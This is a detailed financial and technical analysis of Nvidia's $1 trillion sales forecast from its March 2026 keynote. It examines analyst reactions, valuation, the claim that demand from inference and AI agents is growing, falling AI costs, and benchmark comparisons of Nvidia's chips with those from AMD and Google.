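Nvidia's shares fell over the rest of March, mostly for reasons unrelated to the forecast. The US and Israel were at war with Iran, and investors feared that expensive oil would cause inflation and push up interest rates. RTHK (2026) reported that by 27 March the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had fallen at least 10% from its peak, to its lowest level since early September. Nvidia lost 7.6% over the first quarter, according to Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia investors just had a surprising first quarter* (2026), while the S&P 500 lost 4.8%, according to Yahoo Finance's *A tumultuous quarter just ended*. Nvidia had been down only 1.8% for the year at the close on 16 March, so it must have fallen about 6% in the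 two weeks after the keynote.

By 20 May, just before Nvidia's next results, the shares had recovered from the fall and were up 20% for the year and about 22% above their close on the day of the keynote.

### The favorable reading

Analysts overwhelmingly liked the forecast. Of the 57 who covered Nvidia, 54 recommended buying the shares. Their average price target (an estimate of what a share should trade at, usually about a year ahead) was $267.54. Sherwood News collected many of the notes that banks sent to clients after the keynote, and *Nvidia stock fails to rally after Huang's speech but analysts remain bullish* (Roshan, 2026) reported others.

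| Analyst | Price target | Rise implied from $183.22 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacy Rasgon, Bernstein | $300 | 64% | Rivals cannot match the full range of products; orders point to higher estimates |
| Vivek Arya, Bank of America | $300 | 64% | $20 billion to $30 billion of possible sales per gigawatt; secure supply |
| Dan Ives, Wedbush | $300 | 64% | Inference demand from AI agents |
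| Harlan Sur, JPMorgan | $265 | 45% | Spending will last longer than investors assume |
| Wells Fargo | $265 | 45% | The total beat what investors had hoped for |
| Joseph Moore, Morgan Stanley | $260 | 42% | Customers have to plan two years ahead |
| Ruben Roy, Stifel | $250 | 36% | A price of 25 times expected 2027 earnings |
| UBS | $245 | 34% | Inference, infrastructure and robotics |

Moore conceded that a chipmaker's view of demand two years out deserves "a healthy dose of skepticism". But he thought Nvidia had better grounds for its view than chipmakers usually do. Land and electrical power are scarce, so a customer that wants to open a data center in late 2027 must commit long before then, and Nvidia learns early what the customer will need.

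By then, investors were arguing mainly about how long the spending would last. Sur expected it to last longer than Nvidia's share price implied, because inference was growing and Nvidia was selling to a wider range of customers. Patrick Moorhead, who runs the research firm Moor Insights & Strategy, said that hyperscalers were building three-to-five-year plans around Nvidia's chips. Those plans would run to 2029 or later, which is relevant to fears of a slump in 2028, but they are only plans. Moorhead regarded the $1 trillion as more a projection of demand than a firm revenue forecast.

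Rasgon called the total a snapshot and argued that it would grow, since customers had seven more quarters to place orders. It also excluded several products, as Huang had explained, including Rubin Ultra. Morningstar expected Rubin Ultra in the second half of 2027, so Nvidia might have up to two quarters of sales from a new flagship on top of the $1 trillion.

Goldman Sachs had already been forecasting about as much as Huang announced, so Gene Munster, co-founder of the investment firm Deepwater Management, overstated the news when he said demand was stronger than "even the highest expectations". A "buy" rating also doesn't show that an analyst learned anything from the keynote. Roy, for example, kept his rating and wrote that the new total had "validated rather than raised current estimates".

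### The skeptical reading

The simplest objection was that the forecast wasn't news to investors, because the total was close to existing estimates. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research made this point, according to Wallstreetcn's *Jensen Huang calls out "1 trillion," why is NVIDIA still struggling* (2026), as did Beth Kindig, an investor who argues that Nvidia could one day be worth $20 trillion, in *Nvidia Stock Prediction* (2026). In *Nvidia's $1 Trillion Projection Is Surprisingly Bad News for Investors* (2026), James DePorre, a market commentator with no position in the shares, was struck mainly by how fast people sold on what looked like good news.

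A deeper objection was that Nvidia could meet the $1 trillion forecast in full and see its sales slump immediately after 2027. Nvidia sells equipment, so its sales depend on how much computing capacity customers add each year, and those additions can shrink while use of AI keeps growing. If customers own 100 units of capacity at the end of 2026, add 100 in 2027 and add 70 in 2028, their capacity grows by 35% in 2028, but Nvidia's sales fall by 30% at constant prices.

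Raynovich (2026), in *How NVIDIA's GTC Hype Could Backfire*, argued that the forecast itself implied slowing growth. He reasoned that if Nvidia sold $400 billion in 2026 and $500 billion in 2027, Huang could round the sum up to $1 trillion even though growth was slowing. Raynovich mistakenly treated the forecast as a two-year total. It also included 2025, which strengthens his point because it leaves almost no growth for 2027. But Huang gave $1 trillion as a minimum, so it is weak evidence of how much growth he expected.

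Raynovich's other evidence was mixed. He cited Sightline Climate research finding that 30% to 50% of planned data center projects were unlikely to open by the end of the year. Such delays could reduce Nvidia's 2026 sales, but some of those sales could move to 2027 or 2028. He also noted that Oracle had kept its spending plans unchanged. But Oracle's plans did not reflect those of the largest buyers. Meta and Google had both raised their plans for 2026, and Dolphin Research estimated that the four main cloud companies could spend more than $660 billion that year, up 60%.

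Dolphin Research saw the size of that spending as the problem. Meta planned capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips) of $115 billion to $135 billion, more than half its revenue. If that spending rose another 60% in 2027 while revenue rose 20%, it would take up two-thirds of Meta's revenue. A company can do that for a while if it borrows or has large savings, but it cannot keep raising the share. Few buyers are this large, so Nvidia's sales would fall noticeably if even one of them stopped.

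Nicholas Mersch, a portfolio manager at Purpose Investments, was more worried about how Nvidia's customers were funding their spending. In BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia faces growing scrutiny over AI revenue projections* (2026), he said the big technology companies had at first paid for AI out of free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, but that this cash flow was now falling and they were issuing more debt. Borrowing makes the spending more fragile because lenders can pull back before a company's own managers would. Mersch still thought Nvidia was well placed against its competitors, and his doubts were mostly about its customers.

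Whether those customers can repay the debt depends on how much they earn from their machines. Richard Windsor, an independent analyst, pointed out that Blackwell was also supposed to improve the economics of running AI. He said that competition among data center operators had pushed down the price of computing and that their revenue had stagnated. If the same happened with Vera Rubin, AI users would get cheaper tokens, but the companies buying the racks would gain little and have less reason to buy the next generation.

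Joshua Buchalter of TD Cowen noted that investors in chip companies often look for shares that could double. For Nvidia, that would mean a market value of about $9 trillion, roughly the combined annual output of Germany and India. Several investors had told him they saw more upside in Nvidia's suppliers. This suggests that fear of an AI slump does not fully explain Nvidia's flat share price, because a slump would hurt the suppliers too. Nvidia's size and the threat from rival chips probably explain part of it.

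### Why the forecast barely moved the price

A share is a claim on a company's profits for as long as the company lasts, and the next two years usually account for only a small part of its value. On 17 March, Nvidia's shares traded at just under 22 times the profit per share that analysts expected over the next 12 months, which was about $8.30. Roy's $250 target, at 25 times earnings, implies that he expected a profit of $10 a share for 2027. On those figures, Nvidia would earn about $16 a share between the keynote and the end of 2027, or 9% of the $183 share price. The other 91% depended on later profits and on what Nvidia already owned.

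Suppose Huang convinced everyone that 2027 sales would be 10% higher than analysts had expected, near the middle of the range that the consensus figures suggest. If profits rose in proportion, Nvidia would earn an extra $1 a share that year. What this should do to the price depends on what investors then expect for later years:

- If profits from 2028 onward stay as previously expected, the share is worth about $1 more, a rise of roughly 0.5%.
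- If all later profits are also 10% higher, it is worth up to 10% more, or about $18.
- If customers are only buying in 2027 what they would otherwise have bought in 2028, it is worth almost nothing extra.

An investor could believe the forecast and still have little reason to pay more for the shares. Morningstar, for example, raised its estimate of a fair share price from $240 to $260 because near-term sales looked better, but lowered its forecast of long-term growth. It had "few concerns" about the $1 trillion and took the flat share price as a sign that other investors doubted the figure. They may have, or they may have accepted it and worried about 2028.

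By the end of March the shares were even cheaper. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s PE sinks to seven-year low as war and AI angst weigh* (2026) gives a price-to-earnings ratio of 19.6, the lowest since early 2019 and slightly below the S&P 500's ratio of about 20. Analysts expected Nvidia's profits to grow by more than 70% in its current fiscal year, compared with 19% for companies in the index in 2026. Investors normally pay a higher multiple for faster growth, so the lower multiple meant that they expected Nvidia's growth to fade quickly or wanted extra compensation for the risk.

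A simple valuation model can distinguish between these two explanations. It assumes that profits rise 30% in the second year, in line with analysts' revenue forecasts at the time, and that shareholders eventually receive all profits in cash. It then calculates the later growth needed to justify a ratio of 19.6.

| Annual return investors require | Steady growth after the second year | Or: change in third-year profit, if growth is 5% a year afterwards |
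|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7% a year | 18% fall |
| 12% | 5.8% a year | 19% rise |

If investors required a 10% return, the share price was consistent with a slump in profits in about 2028, much as Moore argued. He calculated a price-earnings ratio of about 17, using earnings figures he chose himself, and said the shares were "discounting a falloff in earnings not yet in evidence". But if investors required 12%, the same price was consistent with another year of healthy growth. The ratio alone therefore cannot show that investors expected profits to fall, only that they were not paying for many more years of rapid growth.

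Microsoft's ratio had also fallen, from 35 in August to about 20, and Alphabet's had gone from almost 30 in January to 24. War and interest rates were pulling down technology shares, while analysts kept raising their estimates of Nvidia's profits, which lowered its ratio further. Art Hogan of B. Riley Wealth considered buying Nvidia at a ratio below the index's "an easy decision". Dennis Dick, a trader at Triple D Trading, was less sure, because technology was changing so fast that AI might no longer run on Nvidia's chips in two or three years. Nvidia's shares rose about 30% between the end of March and 20 May, but that period is too short to test Dick's concern.

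### The worries that remained in May

Nvidia reported its results for the quarter to April on 20 May. Revenue was 85% higher than a year earlier, and the company forecast $91 billion for the next quarter. Analysts had expected about $87 billion on average, but the highest estimate was $96 billion (King, 2026, *Nvidia gets tepid reaction to forecast, boosts investor rewards*). King reported that the shares fell by less than 1%, while Wealth Professional's *Nvidia revenue jumps but shares slide for third time after earnings* reported a fall of 1.6%.

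Slowing growth was still a concern. Melissa Otto of Visible Alpha told the Financial Times that revenue growth would probably slow to about 36% in the next fiscal year, and that the years of huge upward revisions might be over. That is a sharp slowdown compared with 85%, but the outlook for 2027 had improved since March, when analysts' revenue forecasts implied only about 30% growth for the same year.

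Competition had become more prominent. King described the first major challenges to Nvidia's dominance in AI computing, from AMD, Broadcom and Google, and Invezz's *Nvidia delivers record revenue but stock falls on AI growth concerns* (2026) also pointed to rival chips. Nvidia could expect little help from China, where Huang said it had "largely conceded" the market to Huawei. He told investors to expect no approvals to sell advanced chips there.

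Nvidia's dependence on the hyperscalers' budgets also remained an issue, although those budgets had grown to about $725 billion for the year. Huang responded that Nvidia should grow faster than the hyperscalers' capital expenditure because its sales to other customers were rising more quickly. That would make Nvidia less reliant on its largest buyers, but many of the newer customers have weaker finances.

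Nvidia also raised its quarterly dividend from 1 cent to 25 cents a share and approved another $80 billion of share buybacks. Kress said this showed confidence in the company's long-term cash flow. Investors worried about 2028 would keep any cash paid out before a slump, but at May's share price the new dividend came to less than 0.5% a year. Daniel Newman of The Futurum Group thought Nvidia was becoming "more like an Apple", a safe investment, and that people seeking very high returns were looking at smaller AI companies.

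## The argument that inference and agents drive demand

In the six minutes before he announced the $1 trillion, Huang argued that AI would need many more machines because the newest systems do far more computing for each task than the chatbots of two years earlier, and people use them far more. He called the change the "inference inflection" because most of the extra computing is inference rather than training.

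### From chatbots to agents

Huang divided the recent history of AI into three stages, each with its own product. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched at the end of 2022, processes a question once and directly generates an answer of perhaps a few hundred tokens.

Reasoning models followed, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. Before it answers, a reasoning model writes a long chain of thought in which it breaks the problem into steps and checks them. The user may see only a short answer, but the computer has to generate the whole chain. According to NVIDIA's keynote transcript, Huang said o1 was only a little larger than earlier models and attributed the increase in computing to the amount of text it read and wrote.

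His third stage was the agent, and his example was Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. An agent reads files, writes code, compiles and tests it, and tries again if the test fails. Every step is a new request to the model, which usually repeats much of what happened in earlier steps so that the model can take it into account. Huang said every software engineer at Nvidia now worked with one or more such agents.

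He estimated that the computing needed for the work had grown about 10,000 times in two years, and that usage had "probably" grown 100 times. He multiplied the two and said he believed demand for computing had grown a million times. He called this "the feeling that we all have" and gave no data for either estimate.

The last step of the argument connects computing to sales. Huang said that AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic were short of capacity, and that more of it would let them generate more tokens, earn more revenue and build smarter models, which would attract more users.

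### A chat answer and a coding task

How much more computing an agent needs depends on how many requests it makes and how long they are. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, assumed in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that an ordinary request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The input is much longer than a typed question because it includes earlier messages, documents and instructions. By Epoch AI's figures, an average request from a coding agent has about 25,000 tokens of input, and long coding sessions can exceed 128,000.

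Long inputs take more hardware time because the chips have to process the whole input before the model can begin to answer, then read the stored intermediate results from memory for every token of output. Epoch AI estimated that the main Blackwell systems sold by the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion output tokens a second for 8,000-token inputs, 6 billion for 25,000-token inputs and 500 million for 128,000-token inputs. The estimate assumes that they all run Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters. On those figures, each output token takes about 3.3 times as much hardware time with a 25,000-token input as with an 8,000-token input, and 40 times as much with a 128,000-token input.

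Suppose an agent needs 30 requests to find and fix a bug, each with 1,000 tokens of output:

| | Chat answer | Coding task, 25,000-token inputs | Coding task, 128,000-token inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Tokens read | 8,000 | 750,000 | 3.84 million |
| Tokens written | 1,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Hardware time (chat answer = 1) | 1 | 100 | 1,200 |

These multiples are probably too high, because they assume that the chips process every input from scratch. An agent's inputs overlap heavily, so the system can reuse stored results. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, a test of AI hardware from the research firm SemiAnalysis, report that more than 95% of input could be reused. At that rate, the middle column has only 37,500 tokens of fresh input. Adding the output makes 67,500 newly processed tokens, 7.5 times as many as for the chat answer. The true amount of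 computing is between 7.5 and 100 times that of the chat answer, since the chips still have to read the stored results for every token they write.

A 10,000-fold increase is possible for a single task. It would take 250 requests at the longest input length, without reuse, and an agent that works for hours can make that many. But the figure is far too high as an average over all tasks.

Huang gave a much lower figure in August 2026, when he said that an agent uses about 15 to 100 times as much computing as a human user, depending on the task (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). The two figures could be compatible, since people using AI by then were often already using reasoning models. If reasoning multiplied the computing per task by 100 and agents multiplied it by another 100, the total increase would be 10,000 times. But if agents multiplied it by only 15, the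 low end of his August range, reasoning would have to multiply it by nearly 670 to reach the same total.

He also expected the number of agents to grow. Nvidia has about 40,000 employees, and he imagined 400,000 or even 4 million agents working alongside them, "running continuously". With 100 agents per employee, each using 100 times as much computing as a person, Nvidia would use 10,000 times as much computing as its employees do alone. This is a prediction that matches the keynote figure of 10,000, which described growth over the previous two years.

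Some companies already use more tokens than chatbot use would explain. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. That comes to about 23.5 million tokens per employee per day, or as many as 2,600 ordinary chat requests.

### The million-fold claim

Total computing equals the number of tasks multiplied by the average computing per task. With 100 times as many tasks, Huang's million-fold increase therefore requires computing per task to rise 10,000 times on average across everything people do with AI, including quick questions. If agents instead handled 1% of tasks and used 10,000 times as much computing on each, while the other 99% did not change, the average task would need about 101 times as much computing. Total demand would then be up about 10,000 times, a hundredth of Huang's figure.

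The factor of 100 for usage is also unclear. It can't refer to the number of users, because the leading models had hundreds of millions soon after ChatGPT's launch, and 100 times that is more than the world's population. The number of regular users has grown much more slowly. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI more than doubled.

Huang may have been measuring usage in tokens. Google recently said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, and the research newsletter Exponential View estimated a worldwide total of 40 quadrillion a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. According to Epoch AI, both totals had been growing about tenfold a year, which would be 100-fold over two years, the same as Huang's usage factor. But token totals already include long chains of thought and agents' repeated requests, so multiplying their growth by another 10,000 would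 count much of the same growth twice.

Installed hardware grew far less than any of these figures. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of AI chips from all major designers has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or 11-fold in two years. Raw computing speed somewhat understates the growth in capacity to run agents. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) also accounts for memory and the links between chips. On this broader measure, capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing (Li, 2026, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*).

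| | Growth per year | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Installed AI computing | 3.3× | 11× |
| Capacity for agentic inference | 4.6× | 21× |
| Tokens processed | about 10× | about 100× |
| Huang's estimate of demand | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |

The two-year figures for agentic inference and tokens are based on the assumption that growth was the same in the earlier year as in the latest one. Tokens may have grown faster in the earlier year, when the totals were smaller, but they would have had to grow 100,000-fold that year for the two-year increase to reach a million-fold.

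Huang's million-fold figure is better read as a guess at how much more computing people would use if they gave every task to an agent and didn't have to worry about cost. Nvidia can sell to that demand only to the extent that someone pays for it. The amount of computing performed cannot have grown a million times, because the machines to do it did not exist. It is also implausible that the amount customers were willing to pay for at existing prices grew that much. If supply and demand had been in balance in March 2024, and demand had then grown a million times while supply grew 11 times, providers could have met only about one part in 90,000 of the demand two years later, and rental prices would have risen enormously.

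The $1 trillion forecast requires far less than a million-fold increase. If sales are $350 billion in 2026, they would need to rise 30% in 2027. AI chips have delivered about 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023 (Epoch AI, *Trends in AI*, 2026). At that rate, Nvidia's customers would get about 1.9 times as much new computing power in 2027 as in 2026. That would be slower than recent growth. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

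### Revenue and rental prices in 2026

Token counts are weak evidence that customers value AI output, because Google can generate billions of tokens for search summaries that users didn't request. AI developers' revenue is better evidence. Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). It had grown about tenfold in 2025. Epoch AI links the growth in demand in 2026 particularly to coding and other agentic work.

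Recent figures for OpenAI were harder to find. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put revenue per employee in May at roughly $6.5 million for OpenAI and $14 million for Anthropic, both higher than at any large listed technology company. Quilici and colleagues report that enterprise spending on OpenAI's agentic products overtook spending on ChatGPT in April. If so, agents had become a large business at OpenAI as well.

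Both companies spent much of their new money on computing. Anthropic's computing spending reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put it at nearly $10 billion in the third. OpenAI president Greg Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

Anthropic's figures fit Huang's cycle, in which revenue pays for computing and computing brings in revenue. But the company's annualized revenue rose fivefold between the start of the year and May, much faster than its spending on computing. A developer can earn more from each machine by raising prices, serving its models more efficiently or giving more capacity to paying customers. Strong growth in developers' revenue therefore doesn't necessarily bring equally strong growth in Nvidia's sales.

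Rental prices are another test, because they rise when customers compete for existing machines. Epoch AI reported in May that hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30% in 2026. Huang had said in March that prices were "skyrocketing" and that even Ampere GPUs, which Nvidia first shipped about six years earlier, were becoming more expensive to rent. A 30% rise is less dramatic than his description, but it is still striking because better chips were arriving quickly, which normally lowers the value of older ones.

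Providers also rationed computing without raising prices. Anthropic cut its users' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times. It also agreed to rent computing from a competitor, xAI, for up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its computing in 2025.

Epoch AI found that the Blackwell systems sold by the end of 2025, roughly 40% of the world's AI computing, could have handled every token processed worldwide if they had all been processed by a model the size of Kimi K2.6 and inputs were short or of medium length. This seems to contradict the claim that computing is scarce, but a shortage could still arise if many requests had long inputs or went to larger models. Many of the world's AI chips were also being used for work other than answering requests.

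### Training, inference and other uses

OpenAI used most of its computing in 2024 for research experiments rather than for inference or final training runs, according to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. AI developers run many such experiments before they settle on the design of a new model. The 2024 figures predate the boom in agents and are weak evidence about 2026, but they show that a leading developer can need more computing for research than for serving customers.

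The best-known AI developers also used a smaller share of the world's AI computing than their prominence suggests. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the AI computing in operation at the end of 2025. Including the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, the total was probably still below half. These estimates are tentative, partly because Epoch AI had to guess how many chips were in data centers but not yet running.

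Much of the rest went to older or less visible uses. About half of Google's computing for machine learning served its cloud business, whose customers include companies that pay to use Google's Gemini models. At Meta, roughly half of the computing in mid-2025 went to recommender systems, which choose the posts and ads people see. Huang argued that recommender systems and search were moving to large language models, so they are part of his case for inference, though they have little to do with agents.

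The timing also limits how much of the $1 trillion agents can explain. Quilici and colleagues date the takeoff of agentic coding to November 2025, when Nvidia had already made most of the 2025 sales that count toward the total. Customers bought those systems mainly for training, chatbots, reasoning models and recommendations, or in anticipation of agents. Quilici and colleagues report that by August 2026, long agentic sessions dominated traffic on working inference systems. Agents are therefore much more relevant to the sales Huang expected in 2026 and 2027 than to those made in 2025.

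### Cheaper AI and the need for hardware

The same work needs less hardware every year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) calculates the lowest cost at which any model could reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

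Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025), an MIT study, found a 5- to 10-fold annual decline and cited earlier work that found rates from about 3-fold on one mathematics test to 24-fold on another. Roodman and Bye also found that the cost of a newly reached level of performance falls 66% a quarter at first, but only 32% a quarter two years later.

Better chips account for only a small part of the decline. If performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold a year and the cost of a given result falls 13-fold, the remaining factor of almost nine comes from smaller models that match older large ones, more efficient software and competition between providers. Software improvements should worry Nvidia most, since they let customers do more with GPUs they already own. Trask points out in *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved* that a company can install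 a software update the day after someone invents it, while a new generation of GPUs takes months to have an effect. He argues that an openly published improvement could sharply reduce the world's demand for GPUs almost at once.

The usual reply is that people use more AI when it gets cheaper. Whether they also spend more depends on how much their use grows. If the cost of a task falls from $13 to $1 and customers run 10 times as many tasks, their spending falls by 23%. If they run 20 times as many, it rises by 54%.

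So far, hardware sales have boomed even as AI has rapidly become more efficient. Over several years in which the cost of a given result fell about 13-fold annually, the large cloud companies increased their capital expenditure by about 70% a year, and AI developers' revenue grew even faster. Trask's scenario would need a sudden efficiency gain much larger than usual, or customers who respond to it more slowly than they have until now.

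Many customers also move to the newest model, which costs more, rather than do the same work more cheaply. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6, which performed about as well as OpenAI's best model from August 2025. People who chose GPT-5.5 therefore paid a large premium for roughly eight months of progress. *The Price of Progress* likewise found that advances on benchmarks had required more expensive models.

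Tokens grew about tenfold a year and installed computing 3.3-fold, so the world processed about three times as many tokens per unit of computing each year. But efficiency at a fixed level of performance rose almost ninefold a year. By this rough comparison, the remaining factor of about three probably went into better models, longer inputs, and training and research. If customers had kept to the old level of performance, tokens would have had to grow nearly 30-fold a year to keep the same machines busy. Demand for hardware thus depends heavily on people continuing to want better models, and a cheap model good enough for most work would weaken it.

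On a more generous reading, Huang might have meant that today's work would need a million times as much computing if it ran on the models and software of 2024. By the same figures, 11-fold hardware growth and two years of efficiency gains at almost ninefold a year would let the world do about 830 times as much work of fixed quality. Even if the share of computing used for inference had also risen tenfold, the total increase would be about 8,300-fold, less than a hundredth of Huang's figure.

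Prices may also have fallen faster than costs. In a reader comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils H. Lehr noted that investors have covered large losses at AI companies, so part of the price decline may be a subsidy. If the subsidies ended and prices rose, some of the usage encouraged by low prices would disappear. OpenAI's researchers are an extreme example of people who use AI at little personal cost. According to Epoch AI, their use of coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers, was recently doubling about every month. That shows that skilled people can find work for a great many agents, but not that they would pay full price for them.

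Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the high-bandwidth memory shipped through 2027, the fast memory stacked beside AI chips, could support 33 million to 171 million agents running at once on the most capable models. With cheaper models, the number could reach billions. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculate that such a population could easily work more hours than all US knowledge workers do today.

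Programming could absorb a large part of that. The world has about 30 million software engineers, so the lower estimate is about one agent per engineer and the upper estimate nearly six. Nvidia itself plans to have 10 to 100 agents per employee. But the agents would have to run day and night, and in mid-2025 only 47% of developers in a Stack Overflow survey used AI every day. Outside programming, only some workers delegate to AI. In an August 2026 survey of 1,106 employed US adults by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five said that AI now did work they used to give to a coworker or contractor.

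## Nvidia's share of inference spending against rival chips

Growing demand for inference supports the $1 trillion forecast only if customers buy Nvidia's systems to meet it. Several of Nvidia's largest customers also design their own chips, and some now sell them to others. In the keynote, Huang responded to this competition by arguing that a chip's price matters less than the number of tokens it can produce from a fixed supply of electricity.

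### Tokens per watt

A data center's grid connection and cooling limit how much power its computers can use. Once the building is full, its owner can earn more only by getting more tokens from each watt or by charging more for each token. The building costs the same whichever chips go into it. According to Nvidia's transcript, Huang put the cost of an empty one-gigawatt site at about $40 billion, spread over 15 years. He argued that a chip with the wrong design is too expensive "even if it's free".

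Suppose an owner can fill such a site with either of two chips. One set costs $20 billion and the other $35 billion, and both last five years. The building costs another $2.7 billion a year. The cheaper chips produce 3,000 trillion tokens a year, and the owner can sell every token. The table leaves out electricity, staff and interest.

| Chips | Tokens a year | Yearly cost | Profit at $3 per million tokens | Profit at $6 per million tokens |
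|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper | 3,000 trillion | $6.7 billion | $2.3 billion | $11.3 billion |
| More expensive, 20% more output | 3,600 trillion | $9.7 billion | $1.1 billion | $11.9 billion |
| More expensive, 50% more output | 4,500 trillion | $9.7 billion | $3.8 billion | $17.3 billion |

The more expensive chips add $3 billion a year to costs, so they earn more only if their extra tokens sell for more than that. The break-even price is $5 per million tokens if the chips produce 20% more output, and $2 if they produce 50% more.

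Huang's remark about free chips can also be true, but only if the performance gap is large. If the cheaper chips cost nothing, they would earn $6.3 billion a year at $3 per million tokens. The expensive chips would need 78% more output to match that.

The argument also assumes that the owner is short of power. If customers want only 3,000 trillion tokens, the extra output is worthless and the cheaper chips are the better buy. An owner who is short of money would care more about tokens per dollar. On the May earnings call, Kress said operators were short of both power and capital.

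The price of a token depends partly on how fast it arrives. A GPU handles many users' requests together, and larger groups raise its total output but slow the answer to each user. In one setup in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each GPU's output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. The owner would have to charge about 30 times as much per fast token to earn the same income. Huang's $45 tier costs only 15 times as much as his $3 tier, so fast service earns as much as slow service only on hardware that loses less output at high speed.

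Huang saw Nvidia's biggest advantage here. In his illustration, an owner who divides a gigawatt of power equally among four price tiers earns five times as much with Blackwell as with Hopper, and five times as much with Vera Rubin as with Blackwell. Those multiples depend on prices Huang chose and on customers buying everything the site can produce.

### The benchmark behind the keynote chart

Huang's main evidence was a chart based on InferenceX, a benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs continuously. It runs openly available models on each system at many settings and plots total output against the speed each user gets. SemiAnalysis then divides output by power or by estimated cost of ownership, which includes the hardware, the data center and electricity.

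*InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), the latest edition before the keynote, covered nearly 1,000 GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, but no chips from Google or Amazon. Much of the testing used DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The tests were independent, although Nvidia and AMD provided access to hardware and engineers who helped tune it.

In the keynote chart, a GB300 rack produced up to 50 times as many tokens per watt as Hopper. Patel and colleagues found a maximum gain of 100 times over a Hopper H100, but the GB300 used 4-bit numbers and the H100 used 8-bit numbers. Shorter numbers take less memory and time, but they can make a model's answers worse. When both chips used 8-bit numbers, the maximum gain was 65 times.

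These results give Nvidia's customers a reason to replace old GPUs, but they don't show that Nvidia beats its rivals. The results against AMD's MI355X were mixed. The MI355X was competitive with Nvidia's B200 when both used 8-bit numbers and the same open-source software. It fell well behind when the testers combined 4-bit numbers with two other techniques, which were using separate groups of GPUs to read inputs and write answers, and spreading parts of a model across many GPUs. Leading AI developers use all three together.

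Two days after the keynote, AMD's *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* (2026) objected that the chart used 4-bit numbers, short requests and a method that guesses three tokens ahead, all of which favored Nvidia. With 8-bit numbers and no guessing, AMD calculated that the MI355X produced tokens more cheaply than the GB300 at speeds above 60 tokens a second per user. AMD was right that 8-bit numbers are common, and the comparison is useful for customers who run models this way, but it excludes software in which Nvidia had a lead.

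By August 2026, SemiAnalysis had a more realistic test, AgentX, which replays 393 recorded sessions of Claude Code. The results of Quilici and colleagues varied greatly between models:

| Model | Nvidia compared with AMD's MI355X |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AMD matched one B200 setup on cost until Nvidia's software improved on 21 August; other Nvidia setups were already ahead |
| Kimi K3 | AMD beat a GB300 rack on cost for some responses that took 40 to 60 seconds |
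| MiniMax M3 | Nvidia was far ahead |
| Qwen3.5 | Nvidia performed over 20 times better at 90 tokens a second per user |
| GLM 5.3 | Nvidia was up to 5 times as cost-efficient at 150 tokens a second; AMD led over part of the range with its own software |

The GLM result supports Huang's claim about free chips in one case. At 150 tokens a second, with both companies' chips running the same open-source software, AMD's tokens would have cost more than Nvidia's even if AMD had given its chips away. But on the same model, AMD's own software removed Nvidia's lead over part of the range. Few AI laboratories want to use that software, because it lacks features they need. If AMD can move the same improvements into the open-source programs that customers already use, part of Nvidia's advantage could disappear without any hardware change.

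### Google's chips in the same benchmark

Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are chips designed specifically for AI. Google long kept them for its own services and cloud customers, but now also sells them outright. In September, *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) provided the first independent inference results for Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU.

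At 100 tokens a second per user, Ironwood cost an estimated $0.181 per million tokens, counting both input and output, compared with $0.222 for the B200 and $0.276 for the B300. Over most of the range, Ironwood was slower than Nvidia's chips but cheaper to own. At 20 tokens a second, it produced 5% more tokens than either GPU and 50% more per dollar than the B200. However, users waited an average of 5.4 seconds for an answer to begin, compared with 3.8.

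The comparison left out Nvidia's strongest products and settings. It used one model, Qwen3.5, with 8-bit numbers and short requests, on ordinary servers rather than 72-GPU racks. Nvidia still led with 4-bit numbers, which Ironwood cannot process directly. A GB300 rack that used separate groups of GPUs for reading and writing delivered about 30% more per dollar than Ironwood in the middle of the range. Google had not yet finished equivalent software for outside customers, but Ibarra and colleagues expected it to close the gap within months.

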